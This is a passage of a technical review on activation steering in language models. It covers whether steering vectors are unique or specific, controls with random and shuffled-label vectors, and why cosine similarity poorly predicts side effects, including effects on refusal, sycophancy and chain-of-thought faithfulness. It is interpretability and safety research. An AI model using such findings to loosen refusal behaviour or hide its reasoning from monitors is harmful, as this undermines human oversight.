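A small d is also weak evidence of equivalence. With 100 independent outputs per condition, the standard error of d is about 0.14, so a single value of 0.12 is compatible with a true difference from −0.16 to 0.40. Averaging over ten vectors helps, but 0.2 is still an arbitrary cutoff. If steering itself changed a trait by a d of only 0.3, a difference of 0.2 would be two thirds of that effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values near 0.7, for truthfulness and agreeableness, to noisier classifiers. This explanation seems doubtful, because d already divides by the spread of the scores.

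If the two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 both have length 1, the second is −0.54 times the first plus 0.84 times a perpendicular unit vector w. To first order, the second can match the first's effect only if w has 1.54/0.84, or about 1.8, times that effect. This is possible if most of the first vector is null, as in (400, 3, 0). A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much. Cohen's d compares the two steered conditions with each other, so it can't distinguish two strong effects from two negligible ones.

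The sign of a principal component is arbitrary too, so the same analysis could have returned the reverse of the second vector, with a cosine of 0.54. An easy check is to steer with this reversed vector, which should make text more negative if the second vector makes it more positive.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also provides direct evidence that perpendicular components can matter. It split steering vectors into a part along each sample's own activation difference and a part perpendicular to it. Changing the perpendicular part changed the steering strength needed for the concept to appear.

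### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) cites stronger evidence against uniqueness from Jacob and Turner (2024), who searched for perpendicular steering vectors that induce the same behaviour. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model whose activations have 2,048 entries. They started with a vector of length 7 that made the model reply in Python code when added at layer 8. They then optimised a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce similar activations at layer 16. They repeated this, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found more than 800 that made the model write code.

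One reply is that all these vectors may share a small component with a single effective direction g. Pythagoras' theorem limits how large that component can be. If u₁, …, uₘ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, then

cos²(u₁, g) + … + cos²(uₘ, g) ≤ 1

If m vectors are perpendicular to each other and all have the same cosine with g, that cosine is at most 1/√m. So at most 11 such vectors can have a cosine of 0.3 with g, and if there are 800, each cosine is at most about 0.035.

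A cosine of 0.035 is not far above the chance level of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. But the new vectors had a length of about 20 instead of 7, so each could have a component of 0.7 along g. When the experimenter shortened some of them to length 7, the model stopped writing code. If a component of 0.7 along g is enough to make the model write code and the rest of the vector has no effect, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also make it write code. This would be simple to test.

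The bound also implies that the original vector can't be close to g. If its cosine with g were 0.9, the other 799 vectors could each have a cosine of at most 0.015. They would extend only 0.3 along g, compared with 6.3 for the original.

Averages of the vectors provide another test. The plain average of the first 20 didn't produce code, but averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal length gives a vector only 1/√n as long as each one. When the averages were rescaled, they did produce code. This fits the shared-component explanation, because the components along g add up while the rest of each vector points in an unrelated direction. For an average of 20, the cosine with g is √20, or about 4.5, times that of each vector. Rescaled averages gave more mixed results for three other behaviours, including writing science problems.

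More than one direction may also be able to make the model write code. If any of ten perpendicular directions can do so, 800 vectors could each have a cosine of up to 0.11 with the space those ten span. In either case, a vector's success doesn't show that it points towards the effective direction, since hundreds of vectors almost perpendicular to that direction would also succeed.

Something similar can happen without a deliberate search. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet steering with them changed largely the same behaviour, a general tendency to act independently.

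### Vectors that depend on the random seed

Training a steering vector directly can give a different direction each time. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 3 12B examples of a function's inputs and outputs, with a random string of letters in place of the function's name. They trained a vector to add to the model's activations at that string so that the model would predict the outputs. The steered model could also describe the function in words or code, which it had not been trained to do. Five training runs for the same function, differing only in random seed, produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

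A nearly null space would explain this result. If only the component along g affects the training loss, training adjusts that component and leaves the others at their random starting values. If two runs produce vectors with a component of 1 along g and unrelated remainders of length 3, the cosine between the vectors is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though they steer identically. The seeds could also have led to vectors that work in different ways, and the cosines can't distinguish these explanations.

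The learned vectors also had very low cosine similarity to the obvious alternative steering vector, the average activation on the function's real name minus the activation on the random string. In early layers, that difference vector steered well too.

A difference of means doesn't depend on a seed in this way, because a formula determines it once the researcher has chosen the texts. As Braun found, it also usually changes little when computed from only a fraction of the pairs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds its vectors from sparse-autoencoder features. It found cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 between vectors from two random samples of the examples, even though the samples led to noticeably different sets of connections between features. These results show that the method reliably picks the same vector, but many other vectors may work equally well.

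### Comparing with arbitrary directions

Specificity is easier to test than uniqueness because the researcher only needs to compare the steering vector with a sample of other vectors. The result depends on what those vectors have in common with it.

- A random vector of the same length controls for the size of the push.
- A shuffled-label vector comes from the same pairs of texts, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random in about half of them. It controls for the texts and the method.
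- A random vector with matched disruption is scaled until it changes the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does.

The third control is useful because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. For small changes, matching vectors by how much they disrupt the model means matching their lengths under the metric pulled back from the model's behaviour, instead of their Euclidean lengths.

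Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied all three controls to difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, limiting how far accuracy on three general tests could fall, and then measured the effect on new questions. This gave 109 settings, across which steering moved the probability of the relevant answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Raj tested 20 vectors of each control type at every setting.

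| Control | Mean effect, by model | Settings where steering beat the control's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | −0.001 to 0.004 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | −0.011 to 0.009 | 72% |
| Random, same disruption | 0.000 to 0.014 | 84% |

The mean effects of about zero prove little, because a random vector is as likely as its reverse, so first-order effects cancel in the average even if every vector has a large effect. The last column is a better test. A vector no different from the controls would pass it about 5–10% of the time, so the steering vectors clearly did much better than chance. Raj nevertheless treats the percentages as descriptive, because 20 vectors are too few to locate a 97.5th percentile precisely. Raj also notes that specificity doesn't make a direction the only representation of a behaviour.

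In some other studies, random vectors also have an effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that vectors for switching between Chinese and English always worked better than random vectors of the same length, but the random vectors also shifted some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English. The paper recommends judging a vector's specificity against how sensitive the model is to any disturbance.

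Tuning the control vectors' settings can also narrow the gap. Raj used the layer and strength that suited the steering vector. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that searching over layers, strengths and token positions can partly adapt a random vector to a task. On maths problems in 12 languages, its language vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely steered the model at a fixed strength, but they matched the intended directions on several tasks when the method learned to set the strength from the context. A learned strength can carry much of the information that a fixed vector would need in its direction.

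### What shuffled labels leave behind

The shuffled-label control can keep much of the steering vector, even though it looks like the strictest of the three because it changes only the labels. Suppose ten pairs of texts all have the same activation difference d. If shuffling reverses four of them, the average is (6 − 4)/10 × d, or 0.2d, and rescaling it to the original length gives back the steering vector d. If shuffling reverses six, the result is −d.

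Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, work out how much of the direction survives in general. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for pair i and u the steering vector scaled to length 1. Shuffled-label vectors have an average cosine of zero with u, and the standard deviation of that cosine is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, because more pairs shorten the shuffled vector as a whole just as much as they shorten its component along u. Collecting more data therefore doesn't fix the problem.

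If all the differences have the same length, A is at least as large as their directional agreement with the steering vector. Agreement averaged 0.48 for the behaviours that Braun and colleagues found easiest to steer. Shuffled vectors for those behaviours would therefore typically have cosines of about 0.5 or more in absolute value, which makes the control least informative for the vectors most likely to work.

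Luo and colleagues compared a vector that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy with three sets of 320 vectors, all with matched disruption: random vectors, vectors from the space of the top eight principal components, and shuffled-label vectors. The steering vector raised the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23, measured as a difference in scores. None of the random or principal-component vectors did better, but four shuffled-label vectors did. Those four had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it. Across all the shuffled-label vectors, the cosine with the steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.58, and a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5.

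If the same is true of Raj's vectors, about five of the 20 shuffled-label controls at each setting had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector. The steering vector's failure to beat the controls in 28% of settings would then be much weaker evidence against specificity than it appears. Luo and colleagues don't consider the shuffled-label test invalid, because its p-value depends on a separate assumption that the labels within each pair are interchangeable. They recommend also reporting A and the distribution of cosines, which doesn't require running the model again.

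The same experiment shows how a vector can be specific without being unique. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 comparison vectors by their cosine with the steering vector:

| Mean cosine with the steering vector | Effect, as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

The steering vector had a larger effect than every random vector, and reversing it reversed the effect. But vectors about 60 degrees away from it still had 85% of its effect, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the steering vector by behaviour alone. The groups mix three kinds of vector, and the measurements cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact shape of the curve may not hold in other settings.

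Even the unrelated vectors had 29% of the effect. First-order effects should cancel among random vectors, so this suggests that disturbing the model in any direction made it less sycophantic on this measure.

Outperforming arbitrary directions also doesn't show that the intended concept causes the effect. The confounded vector in the cooking example would easily outperform random vectors, because cooking is a real property that the model represents. A better control is a vector or a test for the most plausible rival explanation. Luo and colleagues asked two models about 64 facts, with the user stating either a wrong answer or the right one, and scored the replies in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering against sycophancy helped when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model less accurate when the user was right, as we would expect if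 the vector represented disagreeing with the user.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied a vector that changed whether models offered feedback on a user's text. The paper tested whether the vector did this only by changing the opening words of the reply, with the rest following from them. Steering along a direction for those opening words, with a vector of the same length, did not reproduce the effect. In one model, the change in feedback was exactly as large when the first sentence of each reply was ignored.

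## Whether cosine similarity predicts the effects of steering

If a model's steering vectors for politeness and deference have a cosine of 0.7, steering towards politeness might seem likely to make the model more deferential too. Some researchers use the same reasoning as a safety check, assuming that adding a new steering vector won't affect refusals if it has a low cosine with the vector for refusing harmful requests.

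Cosine similarity does not predict the effect of steering in the invented fear model, where the fear and anger vectors have a cosine of 0.6 but adding the fear vector only switches the text to the first person.

### When a cosine gives the effect

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector vᵢ at one layer and measures behaviour j at a later layer by projecting the activation onto a vector pⱼ. If J is the Jacobian from the first layer to the second, the later activation changes by Jvᵢ. To first order, the measurement therefore changes by

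effect of i on j = pⱼᵀJvᵢ

If all steering vectors have length 1, this is proportional to cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) under two conditions. J must leave directions essentially unchanged, so that Jvᵢ still points along vᵢ, and pⱼ must point along vⱼ, the steering vector for behaviour j. (Strictly, the two can fail in ways that cancel out, as long as Jᵀpⱼ points along vⱼ.)

The vector wⱼ = Jᵀpⱼ is a writing vector like Gangloff's, but it raises a measure of the behaviour instead of a name's score. The effect of i on j is wⱼ·vᵢ. The cosine between two difference-of-means vectors uses vⱼ, a reading vector, in place of wⱼ.

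The effect of j on i is wᵢ·vⱼ, which involves two different vectors and can even have the opposite sign. Take two behaviours, A and B:

- steering vectors: v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8
- writing vectors: w_A = (1, −2) and w_B = (1, 0)

Adding v_A raises both A and B by 1. Adding v_B raises B by 0.8 but lowers A by 0.4 (0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4). Adding (0, 1) lowers A by 2, even though its cosine similarity with v_A is zero.

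Guaranteeing even the sign of an effect can require a cosine close to 1. If the angle between vⱼ and wⱼ is θ, every vector within 90° − θ of vⱼ raises behaviour j, but some vectors beyond that lower it. So vᵢ is guaranteed to raise behaviour j only if cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) exceeds sin θ. When vⱼ and wⱼ have a cosine of 0.5, this threshold is 0.87. In Gangloff's larger model, the emotion vectors had a cosine of 0.09 with the writing vectors for their names, which gives a threshold of 0.996.

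That is the worst case. If the part of vᵢ perpendicular to vⱼ is arbitrary, it will usually have little effect on behaviour j, and the cosine will predict the result fairly well. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that effects rose steadily with the cosine, since many of their comparison vectors were noisy copies of a single steering vector. But in a vector for a different behaviour, the perpendicular part distinguishes that behaviour from behaviour j, and later layers may well use it.

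J may preserve some directions reasonably well over a few layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared the vector of a sparse-autoencoder feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B with the most similar features at other layers. Adjacent layers had features with similar vectors, and both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. Adding the layer-28 vector at earlier layers steered about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. This result concerns one feature and doesn't show whether pⱼ points along vⱼ.

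### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In the largest test, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues defined 67 behaviours, from using humour to refusing borderline requests. They built a difference-of-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. Of these vectors, 52 reliably changed the behaviour they were built for in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

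Ong and colleagues added each of these vectors at five strengths on 96 prompts and generated four answers to each prompt at each strength. A larger language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The cross-effect for each pair of behaviours is the slope of the score against the steering strength. To compare vectors, they multiplied each slope by the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent.

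A typical steering vector had significant side effects on 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to give clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative score, a measure of unrequested suggestions, by 1.09 points.

Several controls suggest that these effects are real. In a small test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Matrices from separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and scores from a judge in another model family largely agreed with the first judge's. The weakest check was against human ratings: one author rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement reached the preset threshold for only four behaviours.

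About 64% of the variance in each matrix of effects lies along a single pattern, in which the model elaborates more or becomes terser. On unsteered text, the main pattern in the scores accounts for only 9–10% of the variance, so overlapping definitions alone don't explain the result. Answer length explains at most 19% of the variance in the effects. Roughly half of the significant effects come mostly from something other than the shift between elaboration and terseness.

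Ong and colleagues then tested how well cosines predict the matrix. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosine to cross-effect for the remaining pairs, and used it to predict the effects involving the omitted behaviour.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Variance explained by ordinary cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
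| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| The same, after removing the vectors' main shared component | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |

The best predictor of steering effects was cosine similarity after whitening in the Gemma models and ordinary cosine similarity in Qwen, but one can't tell which to use without first measuring those effects. Much of what these measures predict seems to come from a component that the steering vectors share. In Gemma-3-12B, however, removing this component from the unwhitened vectors raised the explained variance from 1% to 23%.

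The safety check was no better at predicting the effects of steering. Across steering vectors, the correlation between cosine similarity with the refusal vector and the measured effect on refusal was between −0.22 and −0.11. The confidence intervals exclude correlations above a limit of 0.06 to 0.19, depending on the model. So a low cosine similarity with the refusal vector is not evidence that a steering vector leaves refusals unchanged.

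### Effects with opposite signs

Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, must predict the same effect on B from steering towards A as on A from steering towards B. But among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer has room for caveats, but a model that focuses on its uncertainty may explain less of what it knows.

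These reversals are unlikely to be noise. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to be significant in their observed directions, confirmed all 39 opposite-signed pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

This asymmetry fundamentally limits predictions based on similarity, as Ong and colleagues say, but cosine fell far short of that limit. A symmetric measure can get one of the two signs right for an opposite-signed pair. Since 18–26% of pairs have opposite signs, it could still get 87–91% of all the signs right. The antisymmetric part of the matrix, which no symmetric measure can predict, contains 35–41% of the squared effects. Cosine therefore failed to predict most of what a symmetric measure could have captured.

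### Forecasts from unsteered text

The first-order formula suggests a better forecast, and Ong and colleagues built one from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict the judge's score for behaviour j from activations four or five layers after the steered layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is

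effect of i on j ≈ rⱼ·Wvᵢ

This version replaces pⱼ with rⱼ and J with W. It isn't symmetric, and it covers behaviours that no available vector can steer, because rⱼ only has to detect them.

The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of a held-out steering vector. The values are average rank correlations with the measured effects, for behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

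| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of vᵢ and vⱼ | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The same, after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied to vᵢ directly | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe applied to Wvᵢ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Effects of the most similar vector already tested | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

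The first, third and fourth rows show the effect of relaxing the two conditions in turn. Replacing vⱼ with a probe roughly doubled the correlation in the Gemma models, but not in Qwen. Adding W improved the correlation in all three models.

However, W can differ from the Jacobian because it records how activations at two layers vary together across texts, not how the later activations respond when someone changes the earlier ones. For instance, if an earlier word affects both layers, W can link two directions even though neither influences the other. A more direct test would calculate Jᵀpⱼ from the model.

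The probes seem to be a bigger problem than W, because using the actual change in activations helped noticeably only in Gemma-3-12B. When Ong and colleagues fitted the reading vectors to the measured effects of other steering vectors, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. This method requires extensive steering experiments, so it is no use for predicting effects before any steering is done. But the higher correlations suggest that the direction that best detects a behaviour in ordinary text is a poor guide to how steering changes that behaviour.

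Predicting the sign of an effect is more useful in practice than ranking effects. Among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method with W got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50–58% of the time. Ordinary cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% right among its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The advantage of the method with W is therefore clearest in ranking effects and in the behaviours it can cover.

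The size of an effect depends more on the behaviour being measured than on the steering vector. The behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in effect sizes, while the vector alone explained 5–15%. Some behaviours change easily whatever the vector, and a list of these behaviours identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did.

The last row of the table shows a better use of cosine, which is to find the tested vector most similar to vᵢ and use all its measured effects as the prediction for vᵢ, rather than assume that vᵢ will produce behaviour j because it resembles vⱼ. If vᵢ and vₖ are close, then wⱼ·vᵢ and wⱼ·vₖ should be close for every behaviour j, whether or not any reading vector resembles its writing vector. Part of this method's success probably comes from the main pattern, since vectors that make the model elaborate share many side effects. The method also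 requires measurements of other vectors' effects on the same model.

### Transfers among seven behaviours

Raj ran a similar test on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility. At seven layers in each of four models, Raj steered with each behaviour's vector and measured the effect on the other six, which gave 1,176 transfers. The added vector was 0.2 times as long as a typical activation at that layer. The model chose between two answers, and the effect was the change in the probability of the answer that showed the measured behaviour.

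The average rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29, with individual models ranging from 0.21 to 0.37. To test its significance, Raj reassigned the names of the seven behaviours in all 5,040 possible ways. Only the real assignment gave a correlation that high, so the p-value was 1 in 5,040, the lowest possible. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the cosines and effects, the correlation fell to 0.04. Cosine therefore gave some information about the direction of an effect but almost none about its size.

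Most of the transfers were small. At a depth of 0.42, where the largest effects occurred, the probability changed by an average of 3.6 percentage points. At the other depths, the average was between 0.6 and 1.6 points. Noise can easily change the order when effects this small are ranked by size. Behaviours may also differ in how easily they change, as Ong and colleagues found, and cosine similarity doesn't measure that.

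Raj's correlation of 0.29 is just above the 0.14 to 0.28 that Ong and colleagues found for ordinary cosine, although Raj describes geometry as modestly predictive and Ong and colleagues describe it as failing.

### Text vectors that steer images

Cosines have been more informative when both vectors represent the same concept. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, three models that generate text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they built one vector from pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and another from pairs of edited images.

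Text vectors were then used to steer images, and image vectors to steer text. A judge compared steered and unsteered outputs over a range of steering strengths. Recovery is the transferred vector's overall success divided by the overall success of a vector built from the same kind of data as the output. In UniAR's middle layers, recovery was 84% for text vectors steering images and 74% for image vectors steering text. Vectors for emotion transferred well both ways, but vectors for left versus right hardly transferred.

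Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the cosine between the text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with recovery and an ordinary correlation of 0.22. For text vectors steering images in UniAR, the rank correlation was 0.76. The data points aren't fully independent, because each concept appears at three layer ranges in each model.

Emu3.5 is the exception. Its text and image vectors had cosines near zero for every concept but colour, yet its text vectors steered images slightly better on average than its image vectors did. This is partly because the image vectors were weak. In the middle layers, they scored 0.44 on images, compared with 0.83 in UniAR, so the text vectors had a lower score to match. Zeng and colleagues also tested each vector over its own range of usable strengths. Transferred vectors could be used at larger strengths, which can make up for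 a smaller component along the writing vector.

Two directions can be similar even when the activations they come from are far apart. In UniAR, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Text and image activations lie in separate regions, but the sad-to-happy direction for text had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the one for images.

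### Crowded features

Cosines can also help predict how strongly one needs to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features related to refusal. For each feature, they found the lowest tested steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They compared this strength with the feature's crowding, which is the average cosine between its direction and the 50 most similar feature directions.

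Crowded features needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B and between −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the strongest correlation, −0.27, came from measuring crowding by the closest neighbour alone.

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that adding one feature's direction also moves the activation along the directions of neighbouring features. If those neighbours promote refusal too, they add to the effect. In support of this, the researchers found that the neighbours of easily steered features were on average 3.4 times as aligned with the general refusal direction as the neighbours of the other features. But a feature surrounded by refusal features is probably close to the refusal direction itself, so its neighbours may not be the reason it is easy to steer.

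Crowding predicted how the features ranked by steering strength but almost nothing about the strengths themselves, which took only a few values because the grid was coarse. It wasn't predictive at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B, and the correlation was about 0.01 among the features that could steer Qwen3-8B. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal, using a keyword classifier that missed over 40% of refusals. They also didn't measure side effects, which should be greater for crowded features if their explanation is right.

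### Aligned vectors that do nothing

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) includes failures of prediction in both directions. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They then tried to steer the models towards mentioning the hint in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

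In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from three question sets and from all three combined had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another, far above chance. Steering with them had little effect, apart from a slight increase on one question set. This is consistent with the first-order formula, which predicts that similar vectors have similar effects, even if those effects are small. But agreement between vectors from different datasets is not evidence that steering with any of them will work.

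In Gemma-3 12B, where steering worked, vectors with low cosine similarity to each other often had similar effects. The vectors from two question sets, BBH and MMLU, had a cosine of only 0.04, but the BBH vector still made the model mention hints more often on MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues also trained two vectors by optimisation. These were almost perpendicular to the difference-of-means vectors, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value on the question set used for the comparison. All four methods raised the share of MMLU answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points.

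A steering vector's effect on a new question set depended more on that set than on the one the vector came from. The effect had a correlation of 0.97 with how well the new set's own vector worked there, but only 0.22 with how well the moved vector worked on its original set. The 0.97 is inflated because both measurements used the same test questions. When each measurement used a separate half of the questions, the correlation fell to 0.75, though part of that drop is due to the extra noise in smaller samples.

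These cosines compare vectors from different layers, ranging from layer 3 to layer 15 in the Gemma example. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layers with probes that overfitted badly, so a low cosine may partly reflect the difference in layers. Ong and colleagues ran a smaller control in which each behaviour had its own layer, and found that cosine did not predict the effects of steering.

### Why the results seem to disagree

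Some of the differences come from the baseline. Raj compared steering in one direction with no steering, while Ong and colleagues fitted a slope through strengths on both sides of zero. Suppose that adding a vector lowers a behaviour's score by 1 point and subtracting it lowers the score by 5. Adding the vector suppresses the behaviour compared with no steering, but the slope is positive, because half the difference between the two results is +2. A cosine could at best predict this slope. The other 3 points are lost in either direction, perhaps because any disturbance lowers the score, as Luo and colleagues' results suggested for sycophancy.

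Whether a higher cosine goes with a higher effect also depends on how the researcher labels the behaviours. Suppose one pair of behaviours has a cosine of 0.6 and an effect of 2, and another has a cosine of 0.2 and an effect of 4. The higher cosine goes with the lower effect. If the second pair's target is verbosity and the researcher relabels it as brevity, the pair's cosine becomes −0.2 and its effect −4, so the higher cosine goes with the higher effect even though the model is the same. Ignoring signs avoids this problem but discards the information about direction, which is where Raj found the association.

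Zeng and colleagues' overall correlation is much lower than the 0.76 for one kind of transfer in UniAR because it pools those results with others, including Emu3.5's, which combine cosines near zero with high recovery. Pooling doesn't explain the weak correlations in Ong and colleagues' data, though. Even when the target behaviour was fixed, so that differences in how easily behaviours change no longer mattered, cosine's rank correlations were only 0.14 to 0.23.

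The most important difference between these studies is probably the task. Zeng and colleagues compared two vectors for the same concept, one of which came from the same kind of data as the output. Khan and colleagues compared features they had already selected for their relation to refusal. Raj, like Ong and colleagues, compared vectors for different behaviours, as someone checking for side effects would need to do. Shared confounds in the training prompts, such as length, can also raise the cosines between these vectors.
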